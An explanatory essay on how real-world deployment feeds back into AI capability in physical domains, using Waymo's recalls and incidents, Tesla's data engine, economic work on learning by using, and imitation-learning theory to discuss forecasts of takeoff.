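# Deployment as a source of AI capability: real-world data loops and forecasts of takeoff in physical domains

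## Capability, deployment and the loop between them

In a deployment loop, people use an AI system, the experience from that use improves the system, and the improved system gets more use. The idea matters most for machines that act on the physical world, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots and household robots. Their makers train them on collected data and in simulation before release, then keep changing them based on what happens on roads and in buildings. People disagree about how much of these machines' ability depends on learning after release, and the answer affects forecasts of how fast AI will change physical work.

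Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, completed one such loop in Phoenix in the winter of 2023–24. On 11 December, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane when a Waymo car with no passengers hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software had mispredicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The company began sending out corrected software on 20 December, and every car in the fleet had it by 12 January. A human driver might have learned from the same mistake, but without improving how anyone else in Phoenix drove.

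Waymo said only that it had developed, tested and validated a fix, so it is unclear whether the Phoenix case involved retraining a model on the recorded collisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes retraining as the company's general method, in which software flags poor driving in the fleet's records and improved versions of those moments become training data.

### The terms

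Capability is what a given trained system can do reliably, under stated conditions, at a given time. The power failure that darkened much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows why the conditions matter. Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop and occasionally ask remote staff to confirm the choice. The company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but cars also froze and blocked traffic. Smart Cities Dive reported that the cars sent more confirmation requests than Waymo could handle. The fleet could drive through a dark junction when staff were free to answer a car's question, but could not do so reliably when much of the city was dark at once.

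Deployment means using a system for its real purpose, with real users and consequences, rather than for testing or practice. A physical domain is a field of work, such as driving, warehouse picking or housework, in which the system must act on the material world.

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. A simulator is a program that generates artificial situations for training or testing a policy without risk to anyone. Fleet learning is a deployment loop in which many machines pool their data and all receive the improved system.

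Pooling spreads faults as readily as fixes. In August 2025 Waymo produced a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles. With the new predictions, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo described this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A correction reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

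The update may not have been enough. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, recorded a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations at issue came after the date Waymo gave for having the remedy in place. A fleet can therefore receive an update in two weeks without gaining the capability the update was meant to provide.

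### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Outsiders easily confuse driver assistance with driverless operation. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. With driver assistance at Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human in the driver's seat constantly watches the road, ready to take over and responsible for what the car does. A driverless car at Level 4 needs no human driver within set limits, for instance of place or weather. No human driver is responsible for what it does, and the driver's seat may be empty. People still help these cars remotely by answering questions, as the San Francisco blackout showed, but they do not watch every second of every trip.

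The same car can move between the two arrangements as responsibility for dealing with trouble changes. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, the company said it would keep testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

That difference also affects the data. Supervised miles are miles that software drives while a responsible human watches, and driverless miles are miles with no responsible human driver. When a supervisor takes the wheel, the record contains the events leading up to that moment, followed by human driving. It does not reveal whether the software would have recovered, or how the drivers around it would have reacted if it had not. Waymo claims that nothing substitutes for driverless experience, but the claim needs testing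 because Waymo has more of that experience than its rivals and so has a reason to make it.

### First it works, then it spreads

The usual account of technological change has two stages. Inventors and engineers first make a technology work, and it then spreads through the economy at a pace set by cost, habit, law and the supply of people who know how to use it. Economists who follow Joseph Schumpeter separate invention from diffusion in this way, and much writing on AI and jobs similarly separates what is technically possible from what firms adopt.

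Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives a worked example for computer vision. It identified 414 work tasks in US occupational data that a vision system could take over in some way, surveyed people who do those tasks about how accurate a system would need to be, and estimated the cost of building one that accurate. About 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but weighted by pay, only 23% of workers' tasks were both feasible and cheaper to automate.

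A small bakery shows why a task that AI can do may not be worth automating. Five bakers earning $48,000 each spend roughly 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery might save enough to justify the cost, as might a supplier serving many bakeries. The researchers estimate that selling vision systems as a shared service would make nearly four times as many tasks worth automating.

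For a task like this one, the two stages are clearly separate, because the bakery's decision doesn't change what the system can do. The accuracy the bakery needs is known, general image collections supply much of the training data, and the owner can decide whether to buy the system using simple arithmetic.

The picture also explains why people ask whether capability or deployment is holding back a lagging domain, since the two problems need different remedies. If the machines are not good enough, the remedy is research, and a new law or a cheaper vehicle will do little. A better model will do little if something other than the machines' ability is in the way. Trucking offers a clear recent example of this second problem. When a lorry stops on a highway shoulder, US rules expect its driver to set out warning devices on the road, and a driverless lorry has nobody to do this, however well it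 drives. Regulators have now exempted such lorries so that they can use warning beacons mounted on the cab, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported.

Freeways are a harder case. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said the company had been aiming at them since Google began the project in 2009, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Paying passengers got their first driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". By that account, the sixteen-year wait was due to limited capability. But mastery in his sense means handling rare events, and a company has to drive a great many freeway miles to find out what those events are.

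### How a loop disturbs the picture

If a system gains some of its capability from being deployed, then anything that blocks deployment also limits capability. That makes it harder to tell whether a lagging domain is held back by capability or by deployment.

Waymo's experience in San Antonio shows how deployment can improve capability. The company opened service there in late February 2026. In April, one of its empty cars tried to cross a flooded street and was swept away. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it in September with software that detects floodwater better and alerts that respond faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a narrow fault in which a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly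 impassable flooded lane. If San Antonio had refused to let Waymo in, the software might have kept this fault, which had little chance to show up in drier cities. The two-stage picture implies instead that Waymo would have lost some customers and its software would have been exactly as good as before.

Developers can also learn in this way without an accident. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars met active emergency vehicles about once every 100 miles. From those encounters, the company learned that firefighters and police are more reassured when a car turning round at a blocked street starts by reversing rather than pulling forward. A simulator probably wouldn't have revealed this, because the lesson concerns how people feel about a manoeuvre that was safe either way.

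Waymo's freeway ban shows that failures in deployment can also reduce deployment. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into active work lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, changed the software and began to return on 25 June. Its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of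 Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways until it could demonstrate effective corrections. The company then suspended freeway trips in all its other US markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

The regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they could not drive there reliably, so the obstacle to deployment is a lack of capability. But the ban also ends the driverless freeway miles that revealed the failures, and Waymo has to show that it has fixed them without those miles. This does not make the ban a mistake, because the cars were exposing construction workers to risk without their consent while the fleet learned to handle construction zones.

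The effect of losing these miles depends on how well Waymo can replace them. It still has its records of the incidents, a simulator in which to vary them, and specialists who can drive the same stretches of road. If these are nearly as good, the ban costs the company little besides revenue, and the two-stage picture needs only a small correction. If they are a poor substitute, every restriction on use also limits learning, and a domain can stay restricted because its systems can't get the experience they need to improve.

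### Takeoff and the pace of physical loops

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or the growth it drives, becomes much faster than before. The most discussed route is through software, where AI systems help write better AI systems, which then help more. This loop can run as fast as computers can run experiments. But people also need food, buildings, transport and care, and an economy cannot grow explosively for long if the machines that would have to provide them improve at the old rate. A forecast of takeoff therefore has to cover physical domains, where AI systems may have to wait for real-world events to learn some of what they need.

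Waymo's recalls give a rough idea of how long one turn of the loop takes. They include the cases above and a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and rolled forward into another vehicle.

| Situation | First event described | Update complete | Days between | Source |
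|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 | Waymo |
| Stopped school bus | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | NHTSA |
| Freeway construction zone | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | NHTSA |
| Officer hidden from view | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 | AutoSpies, The Straits Times |

These four cases all ended in recalls, so they are not a representative sample of the changes Waymo makes. Better AI could shorten the part of the interval spent on diagnosis, coding and simulated testing, but it would do less to shorten the waits before and after that work. The fleet has to encounter a pickup being towed backwards before anyone knows that this is a problem, and after the repair it has to encounter enough closed lanes or school buses to show whether the repair works. A larger fleet shortens both waits, which is one reason fleet size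 might affect how well the cars learn to drive.

Three questions follow. Which improvements need real deployment, and which could a company get from simulators, test drivers or human demonstrations? If capability depends heavily on deployment, does it still make sense to ask which of the two is holding a domain back? And if there is a takeoff in software, when and how abruptly would it reach roads, warehouses and homes?

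## What deployment produces and how it returns to the system

When an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company gained a record of the water, the road and what the car did, which it could use to train later software. The incident also revealed a situation that Waymo's testing had missed and gave the company a reason to change how it ran the fleet. That same day, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, Waymo altered its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood.

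Deployment produces training data, rare cases and operational learning. Training data is the recorded experience that a developer uses to adjust a model. A rare case, or edge case, is a situation too infrequent to appear reliably in data collected before deployment. Operational learning is what an organisation learns from running a system and keeps in its procedures, maps, staff and support tools as well as in the model. One flooded street can yield all three, but they return to the system at very different speeds. Waymo changed the maps within a day, but software that detected floodwater better did not reach San Antonio until September.

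### Waymo's outer and inner loops

Most of what a fleet records adds little to training. A car that follows another down a dry street for ten minutes adds almost nothing to the millions of similar recordings the fleet's owner already has. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists main challenges for the company's machine-learning systems that include finding the most valuable data and shortening the delay before models learn from the latest driving.

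Waymo calls its process for learning from real-world driving its "outer loop". Suppose a car waits two minutes behind a parked delivery van because its software has misclassified the van as the back of a queue. The Critic, a model Waymo trains to evaluate driving, flags the wait in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates a better version of the event, in which the car steers round the van after a few seconds, and adds it to the training data. After retraining the driving model, Waymo tests it in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone. Waymo releases the new version only if a review under its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk. The Critic then reviews records from the cars running the new version, and the process repeats.

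A later description, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, adds a step between flagging and retraining. Software called an auto-labeller sorts the extracted recordings into categories so that people don't have to. The Critic also evaluates qualities other than danger, such as how comfortable the braking feels and how smoothly the car turns. Waymo supplements the Critic's findings with feedback from riders and local communities.

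Generating the better version matters most, because if Waymo trained its model to copy whatever the cars had done, the next version would learn to wait behind vans. But the car in the example never pulled out, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had; another driver might have been overtaking at that moment. The recording shows that something went wrong, but Waymo needs a simulator to estimate whether pulling out would have gone better.

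The inner loop runs entirely in simulation. Waymo uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries actions, receives rewards or penalties for the results, and gradually learns to favour the actions that score well. In simulation, a car can repeatedly make dangerous mistakes, such as pulling out in front of an overtaking driver, without hurting anyone. It also gets far more practice, since the Critic reviews millions of road miles a week, but tens of billions of miles in simulation.

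Simulated traffic has to respond to what the simulated car does. The simplest simulator replays a recording, so the other cars move exactly as they did originally, even if the simulated Waymo brakes in front of them. Waymo found such replays insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users react. The model can then learn from the effects of its own actions, provided that the simulated drivers react as real ones would.

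The inner loop lets the model try actions and get results, but only in situations the simulator can produce. The outer loop adds situations nobody thought to simulate, but each happened only once and in only one way. Waymo combines the two by using real scenes as the basis for simulated ones. Its engineers can type a description of different weather or a different time of day, and the simulator redraws the scene to match. They can turn one flooded street into hundreds of simulated versions, but all of them will share any errors in how the simulator models water.

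### Tesla's data engine

Tesla's data loop relies on its customers' cars. Tesla cannot upload everything they record, so much of the selection has to happen inside the car. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained the method at a computer-vision workshop in June 2021. At the time, Tesla wanted its cars to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone, so that it could stop fitting radar.

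Tesla's engineers first trained a network on a modest set of examples and sent it to customers' cars in what the company calls shadow mode, where it made predictions but did not control anything. They also wrote 221 triggers, each a rule for saving a clip when something looked wrong. One trigger fired when the radar and the cameras disagreed about the car ahead, and another when the network detected brake lights on a car that was speeding up. The cars sent the clips to Tesla, where a larger and slower system labelled them with help from human checkers. The engineers then retrained the network on the labelled clips and sent it out again. They ran this cycle seven times and ended with about a million ten-second videos.

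The automatic labelling worked because Tesla's computers could use later footage. A car has to estimate the speed of the vehicle in front from what its cameras have seen so far. A computer processing the saved clip also has the next few seconds, so it can track a vehicle that disappears behind spray and reappears. It can therefore label the moment when the vehicle is hidden more accurately than the car could have judged it, and the car's network learns from those labels. Once a network was good enough, Tesla released it to customers over the air.

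Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, presented a newer form of the engine at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. By then a single large network turned camera images into steering and acceleration. Tesla still used triggers to pick unusual moments from the fleet, and it had added a learned simulator for testing the network and training it further.

This changes what counts as a right answer. In 2021 the network had to estimate a physical fact, the speed of another vehicle, which could be checked in hindsight. A network that outputs steering commands can learn from what human drivers did, and these examples are easy to collect because every customer supplies them. But it is harder to tell in hindsight whether a driver was right to change lanes. The driver might have been careless, or might have chosen between two equally good options.

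### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 presented Waymo with a familiar problem on a rare scale. Its cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. The practice of having them request confirmation from remote staff dated from the company's early deployment, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes it as effective in smaller outages. But the company had not previously dealt with requests from a large part of its San Francisco fleet at once.

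Waymo said at a city hearing in March that it had about 70 people on duty at any time to help all its cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each answer takes half a minute, 70 people can handle 140 requests a minute. The cars hardly wait when 130 requests arrive each minute, but at 200 a minute the queue grows by 60 every minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes, with some of the waiting cars in the middle of a junction. Each car drives the same way as the others, so a reviewer who looked at one car's record would see cautious driving and a reasonable request for help.

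Sources measured the disruption differently. The Voice of San Francisco gives almost 1,600 stoppages of Waymo cars across the city, while CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. In January, Waymo's lawyer told the state's utilities regulator that the number of cars stalled by the delays was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). The company later shared data on stoppages, and San Francisco officials relied on it in a filing to the same regulator, along with reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

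The cause is also less settled than Waymo's account suggests. Waymo blamed the backlog of requests, but CBS News reported that mobile networks also failed, so cars lost contact with the company altogether. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Both problems could have occurred that night. Having cars request help less often would ease a backlog, but they would still need the ability and permission to act on their own when they lose their connection.

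Waymo's software change mainly addressed the backlog. The company began sending its fleet information about regional power cuts, so that a car could identify why a traffic light was dark and cross the intersection more decisively.

Waymo began changing its procedures during the outage, when it paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it promised to revise its emergency plans, coordinate more closely with the mayor's office and update its training for police and firefighters. The city had good reason to want these changes, because Waymo's telephone line was inadequate, a problem that driving data would not have revealed. One member of the emergency department's staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*,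 and officials got through only after the mayor called personally.

It is hard to tell whether the repairs worked without another large power cut. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked the state for stricter rules on major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The cars may have stalled for different reasons in July. But if the lesson of December was that many cars can get stuck together when a city is under strain, Waymo had not fully solved that problem by July.

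### The school buses

The school-bus fault took weeks to find, even though Waymo was watching for trouble, whereas the power cut was obvious within hours. The release that caused the fault reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring, without any police citation, detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then drove on. A single incident like this could have had many explanations, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause only in October, after investigating a rise in the rate of such events.

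On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and the last car received it on 17 November. Waymo took 38 days to find the fault and decide what to do, then 18 days to validate and distribute the correction. In December a more senior board compared the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses and chose to declare a recall. The chronology Waymo gave NHTSA includes a good deal of work by engineers and committees, so the loop is less automatic than the company's general description suggests.

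Officials in Austin saw little sign of a correction. The school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 and had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place, but the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, but that cannot explain the violations in December and January.

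In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. "The Waymos were not learning," another district official told The Texas Tribune (2026), adding that human drivers tend not to reoffend once they get a ticket.

Human drivers in Austin still pass the district's buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, which complicates the comparison with Waymo. The company said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide and that it was confident they did better than people, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus in Austin, and neither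 side has given that number. The official was right on a separate point, though, because a ticket is supposed to change the driver who gets it, and 24 violations by a fleet running the same software are in one sense the work of a single driver.

One of the January violations had a different cause from the fault that Waymo had corrected. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty car that stopped for a bus on the morning of 12 January. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The November correction was meant to prevent cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way. It could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this violation, because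 the employee made the mistake.

The recall remedy was entirely software: the correction and some other improvements around school buses. The district's main procedural request was that Waymo stop driving during the hours its buses ran, and the company refused. Pausing would have protected the children at once, much as the flood rules kept cars off dangerous roads while engineers worked on the software.

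NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars and will examine both the causes of the later incidents and the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records what it did.

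The date the problem began is also in some doubt. Waymo told the regulator that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). If any of those came before August, the release was not the only cause, and a correction aimed at it would have left part of the problem unfixed.

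### Learning by doing and learning by using

Economists studied operational learning long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, published in 1962, starts from the observation that factories get better at making things with practice. Aircraft manufacturers had found that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was roughly proportional to N to the power of −1/3. Each doubling of total output therefore cut the labour per airframe by about a fifth. Arrow also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years without new investment.

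Arrow treated this improvement, which Horndal achieved without needing a research programme, as a by-product of ordinary production. He also pointed out that a firm does not capture all the benefit of what it learns, because others can use it too, so a market left to itself will invest too little. This point applies only partly to driverless cars, because Waymo owns its fleet and keeps its records private, and rivals learn little from them beyond what appears in recall reports.

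Arrow's examples concern the maker of a product, but a company could build ten thousand cars without finding out how any of them behaves in floodwater. In his 1982 book *Inside the Black Box*, Nathan Rosenberg distinguished learning by doing from learning by using, which begins only after a product reaches its users. His main example was the aeroplane. Engineers could not predict how parts would wear over years of service, so airlines and manufacturers learned from experience how often an engine needed an overhaul.

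Rosenberg divided the results into two kinds of knowledge. Embodied knowledge leads to a change in the product, such as a redesigned engine part, while disembodied knowledge leads to a change in how people use an unchanged product, such as a longer interval between overhauls. Waymo's November correction for school buses is embodied in the software. Its flood rules of 20 April are disembodied, since they kept the cars away from water without making them better at judging it.

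Disembodied changes are quick, but they depend on somebody knowing where the danger is. After the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to track and respond to closures better. Those measures did not prevent the Bay Area incidents a month later. The remedy Waymo then reported to NHTSA combined both kinds of knowledge. New software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected a possible one, while new procedures identified planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

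Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre asked why people find such problems only in use. *How Learning by Doing Is Done* (1995) traces 27 problems with two new circuit-board assembly machines during their first years in a manufacturer's factory. For each problem, they tried to establish why the designers had not found it earlier.

One of the machines used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. Engineers sent to investigate found that it failed on light yellow boards. The factory's staff knew that boards came in different colours, but it had not occurred to them that the designers would care. The sample boards they had sent to the laboratory early on happened to be green.

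In cases like this, the information existed before anyone installed the machine, but nobody could pick it out from everything else there was to know about the factory. Other problems arose because people found new uses for the machines once they were running and changed the work around them, so the information designers needed did not exist beforehand.

Waymo has met both kinds. Before the power cut, it knew how many cars it had, how many remote staff were on duty and when a car would ask for help. Anyone who combined these facts with a map of the electricity network could have predicted the queue. The second kind appeared when firefighters and police asked for a way to move a stopped Waymo by hand and Waymo built one. Officers then had to move stalled cars themselves during the power cut, and the head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that her colleagues were becoming the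 company's default roadside assistance. Waymo could not have learned of that complaint before it built the feature and ran enough cars to make moving them a burden.

The distinction affects how much learning requires deployment. A developer could find more problems like the yellow boards in advance by asking better questions, sending people to watch the work, or running more varied simulations, but it cannot learn beforehand what users will do with a machine they have never had. Von Hippel and Tyre's study does not show how common each kind of problem is in general. It covers two machines in one industry, and it starts from problems that surfaced in the factory, so it leaves out those the designers caught in the laboratory.

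### How a loop fails

A deployment loop can run for a long time without improving anything. To learn from an attempt, a developer has to find out whether it succeeded, which is often expensive in physical work. A chess program gets the result at the end of every game, but a car that illegally passes a school bus when no child is crossing still finishes its trip on time, and its passenger may give it five stars. Waymo's recall for such violations involved no collisions. Austin's school district could count the violations because it had paid for cameras on every bus, and a district without them would have had much less to report.

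The Critic is Waymo's attempt to produce this signal cheaply. It works best on faults that show in the car's records, such as hard braking, and will do worse where success depends on what other people think. A household robot would have the same trouble, because it can check that it has put the plates in a cupboard but can't easily check whether the owner will be able to find them.

People also interfere with the data when they help. If a police officer moves a stalled car, nobody can tell whether it would have driven off by itself ten seconds later or blocked the street for an hour. Waymo similarly warns that human supervisors may smooth over novel situations without noticing. People are often right to intervene, though, as when a firefighter moves a car from in front of a burning building.

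A mistaken answer from remote staff can make a model worse if a company uses it as a training label. The answer given on 12 January, for example, would train the model not to recognise a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as a school bus with active signals. It is not known whether Waymo uses answers in this way. A company that did could guard against such errors by comparing each answer with the rest of the recording, as Tesla's labelling system did when it used later frames to correct earlier estimates.

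Labels that come from software carry a related risk, because a system that learns from its own judgements can confirm its own mistakes. Waymo says that without a strong Critic its driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But the company develops its driver, simulator and Critic from one underlying model, which it presents as an advantage because improving that model helps all three. A blind spot in the model could also affect all three. If the model does not recognise a certain kind of road sign, the car may drive past it, the Critic may not flag the mistake, and the simulator may never generate a scene in which the sign matters.

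How often this happens is hard to judge from outside. Waymo trains the three versions for different tasks, and its large judging models can catch things that the smaller ones in the cars miss. The cars also have a separate layer of software that checks each planned movement against physical limits and traffic laws. The best protection is probably evidence that the company's models never process and so cannot corrupt, such as a citation, a rider's complaint or footage from a school bus. A developer loses this check if it treats such evidence mainly as a public-relations problem.

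Finally, a change that improves one thing can break another, as the August release did when its new predictions set off an older feature beside school buses. Each part may have been reasonable alone. Doubling the number of features in a system from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs that might interact from 4,950 to 19,900. Nobody can test every pair in every kind of traffic, so developers rerun a large set of old situations on each new version and hope that any harmful interaction shows up in one of them.

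Releasing software gradually limits the harm, because a fault shows up in a few cars before it reaches the rest. But it slows the data loop, and it helps only if the fault is common enough to appear in those few cars. Even then, fixing the fault may increase another risk. Since the freeway recall, for example, Waymo's cars give construction zones more priority over other hazards and slow down when they suspect one. A car that slows for a construction zone that isn't there may be hit from behind, so Waymo now has to watch for that too.

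## Which experience only deployment can supply

A developer could teach a car to drive by recording careful drivers for thousands of hours and training a policy to copy them. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so most of the recordings would show the car there. Sooner or later the policy steers slightly wrong and leaves the car half a metre from the kerb, where it has few examples to go by. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too and may take the car somewhere the human drivers never went, a problem researchers call compounding error.

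Compounding error is a good reason to think that a machine has to act for itself before it becomes reliable, but it doesn't follow that the machine has to be in service with real customers.

### How much a small error can cost

Imitation learning means training a policy to copy recorded examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) limits how much worse than the expert a policy can do when it drifts away from the situations the expert reached. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert reached. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

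On a task of 100 steps, a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps (T = 100, ε = 0.0001) makes an average of 0.01 mistakes per run. In the worst case, every mistake comes on the first step and the policy never recovers, so each one spoils all 100 steps. Mistakes then add an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1 spoiled step per run, which equals T²ε. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average would be 0.01.

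Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The developer first trains a policy to copy an expert's examples, then lets it act and asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it got into. The developer adds her answers to the examples and retrains the policy on all of them. After several rounds, the examples cover the places the policy actually goes, including the strip beside the kerb.

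Now let ε be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the policy itself reaches. The bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 1 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

Both figures are worst-case bounds, and a real policy may do much better than either. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, because a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps in the middle of the lane may err more often beside the kerb. u is small only where the expert could recover. No expert can recover a car that has gone off a bridge, so u might be as large as T there, which would make the two bounds the same.

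### A dispute about long tasks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that plain copying is less fragile than the T² bound suggests. They analysed a common training method that penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same situations. So the chance that the policy ever strays on its own run equals the chance that the expert's run contains a step where the policy would have chosen differently. A developer can estimate this chance from recordings of the expert alone. They showed that the upper bound on it falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long each run is.

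For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the newer analysis puts the extra cost at no more than 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n. Here n is the number of recorded runs, R is the most a whole run can cost, |Π| is the number of policies the training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task matters only through R. If only finishing the job counts, R is 1 and the length has no effect. If every step counts, R equals the number of steps, T, and a task twice as long needs twice as many recorded runs, where the older analysis required four times as many.

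This holds only if the policy can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same kind of network as the expert. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, either with a simulated walking figure or in an Atari game. A company that copies human drivers cannot assume that its policy meets this condition. A driver may slow down because she has heard a siren that the car's sensors did not record, and a policy that relies on those sensors cannot learn why she slowed down.

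Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that asking an expert for corrections does not, in general, improve on plain copying. They still expected corrections to help in practice, and built small examples in which they do. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but the next move can correct any mistake in it. A policy trained only on recordings has to learn the hard move, while one that can practise learns the easy correction instead.

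*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reached a more pessimistic result for machines that steer, push or lift. A chess move either matches the expert's or doesn't, but a steering angle learned from a limited set of examples is almost always off, if only by a hundredth of a degree. The policy therefore disagrees with the expert from the start, and an argument about how long it can avoid the first disagreement no longer helps.

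Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when a policy learns by imitating recordings, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where a disturbance would die away by itself. An error that grew by 10% a step, for example, would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The same recordings may fit two machines that respond differently to a command, and a correction that steadies one will unsettle the other. Sending no commands would be safe on both, but it would not reproduce the recorded behavior. On a simulated system that the researchers designed to be hard, sending no commands eventually worked better than every policy they had trained.

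The strongest version of the result covers policies that turn each situation smoothly into a single action, plus some fixed noise. Robot developers often have the machine carry out a short sequence of actions before it looks again, or use diffusion models, which build up an action by gradually refining random noise. Either technique can avoid the exponential growth in errors, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. But if the machine is unstable by nature, like a broom balanced on a palm, no method that learns only from recordings is safe in the worst case. Still, many machines may never come near that worst case. The walking figure in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow.

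How much practice a robot needs therefore depends on the robot and on how varied its demonstrations are. All of these results hold whether or not the robot practises with customers.

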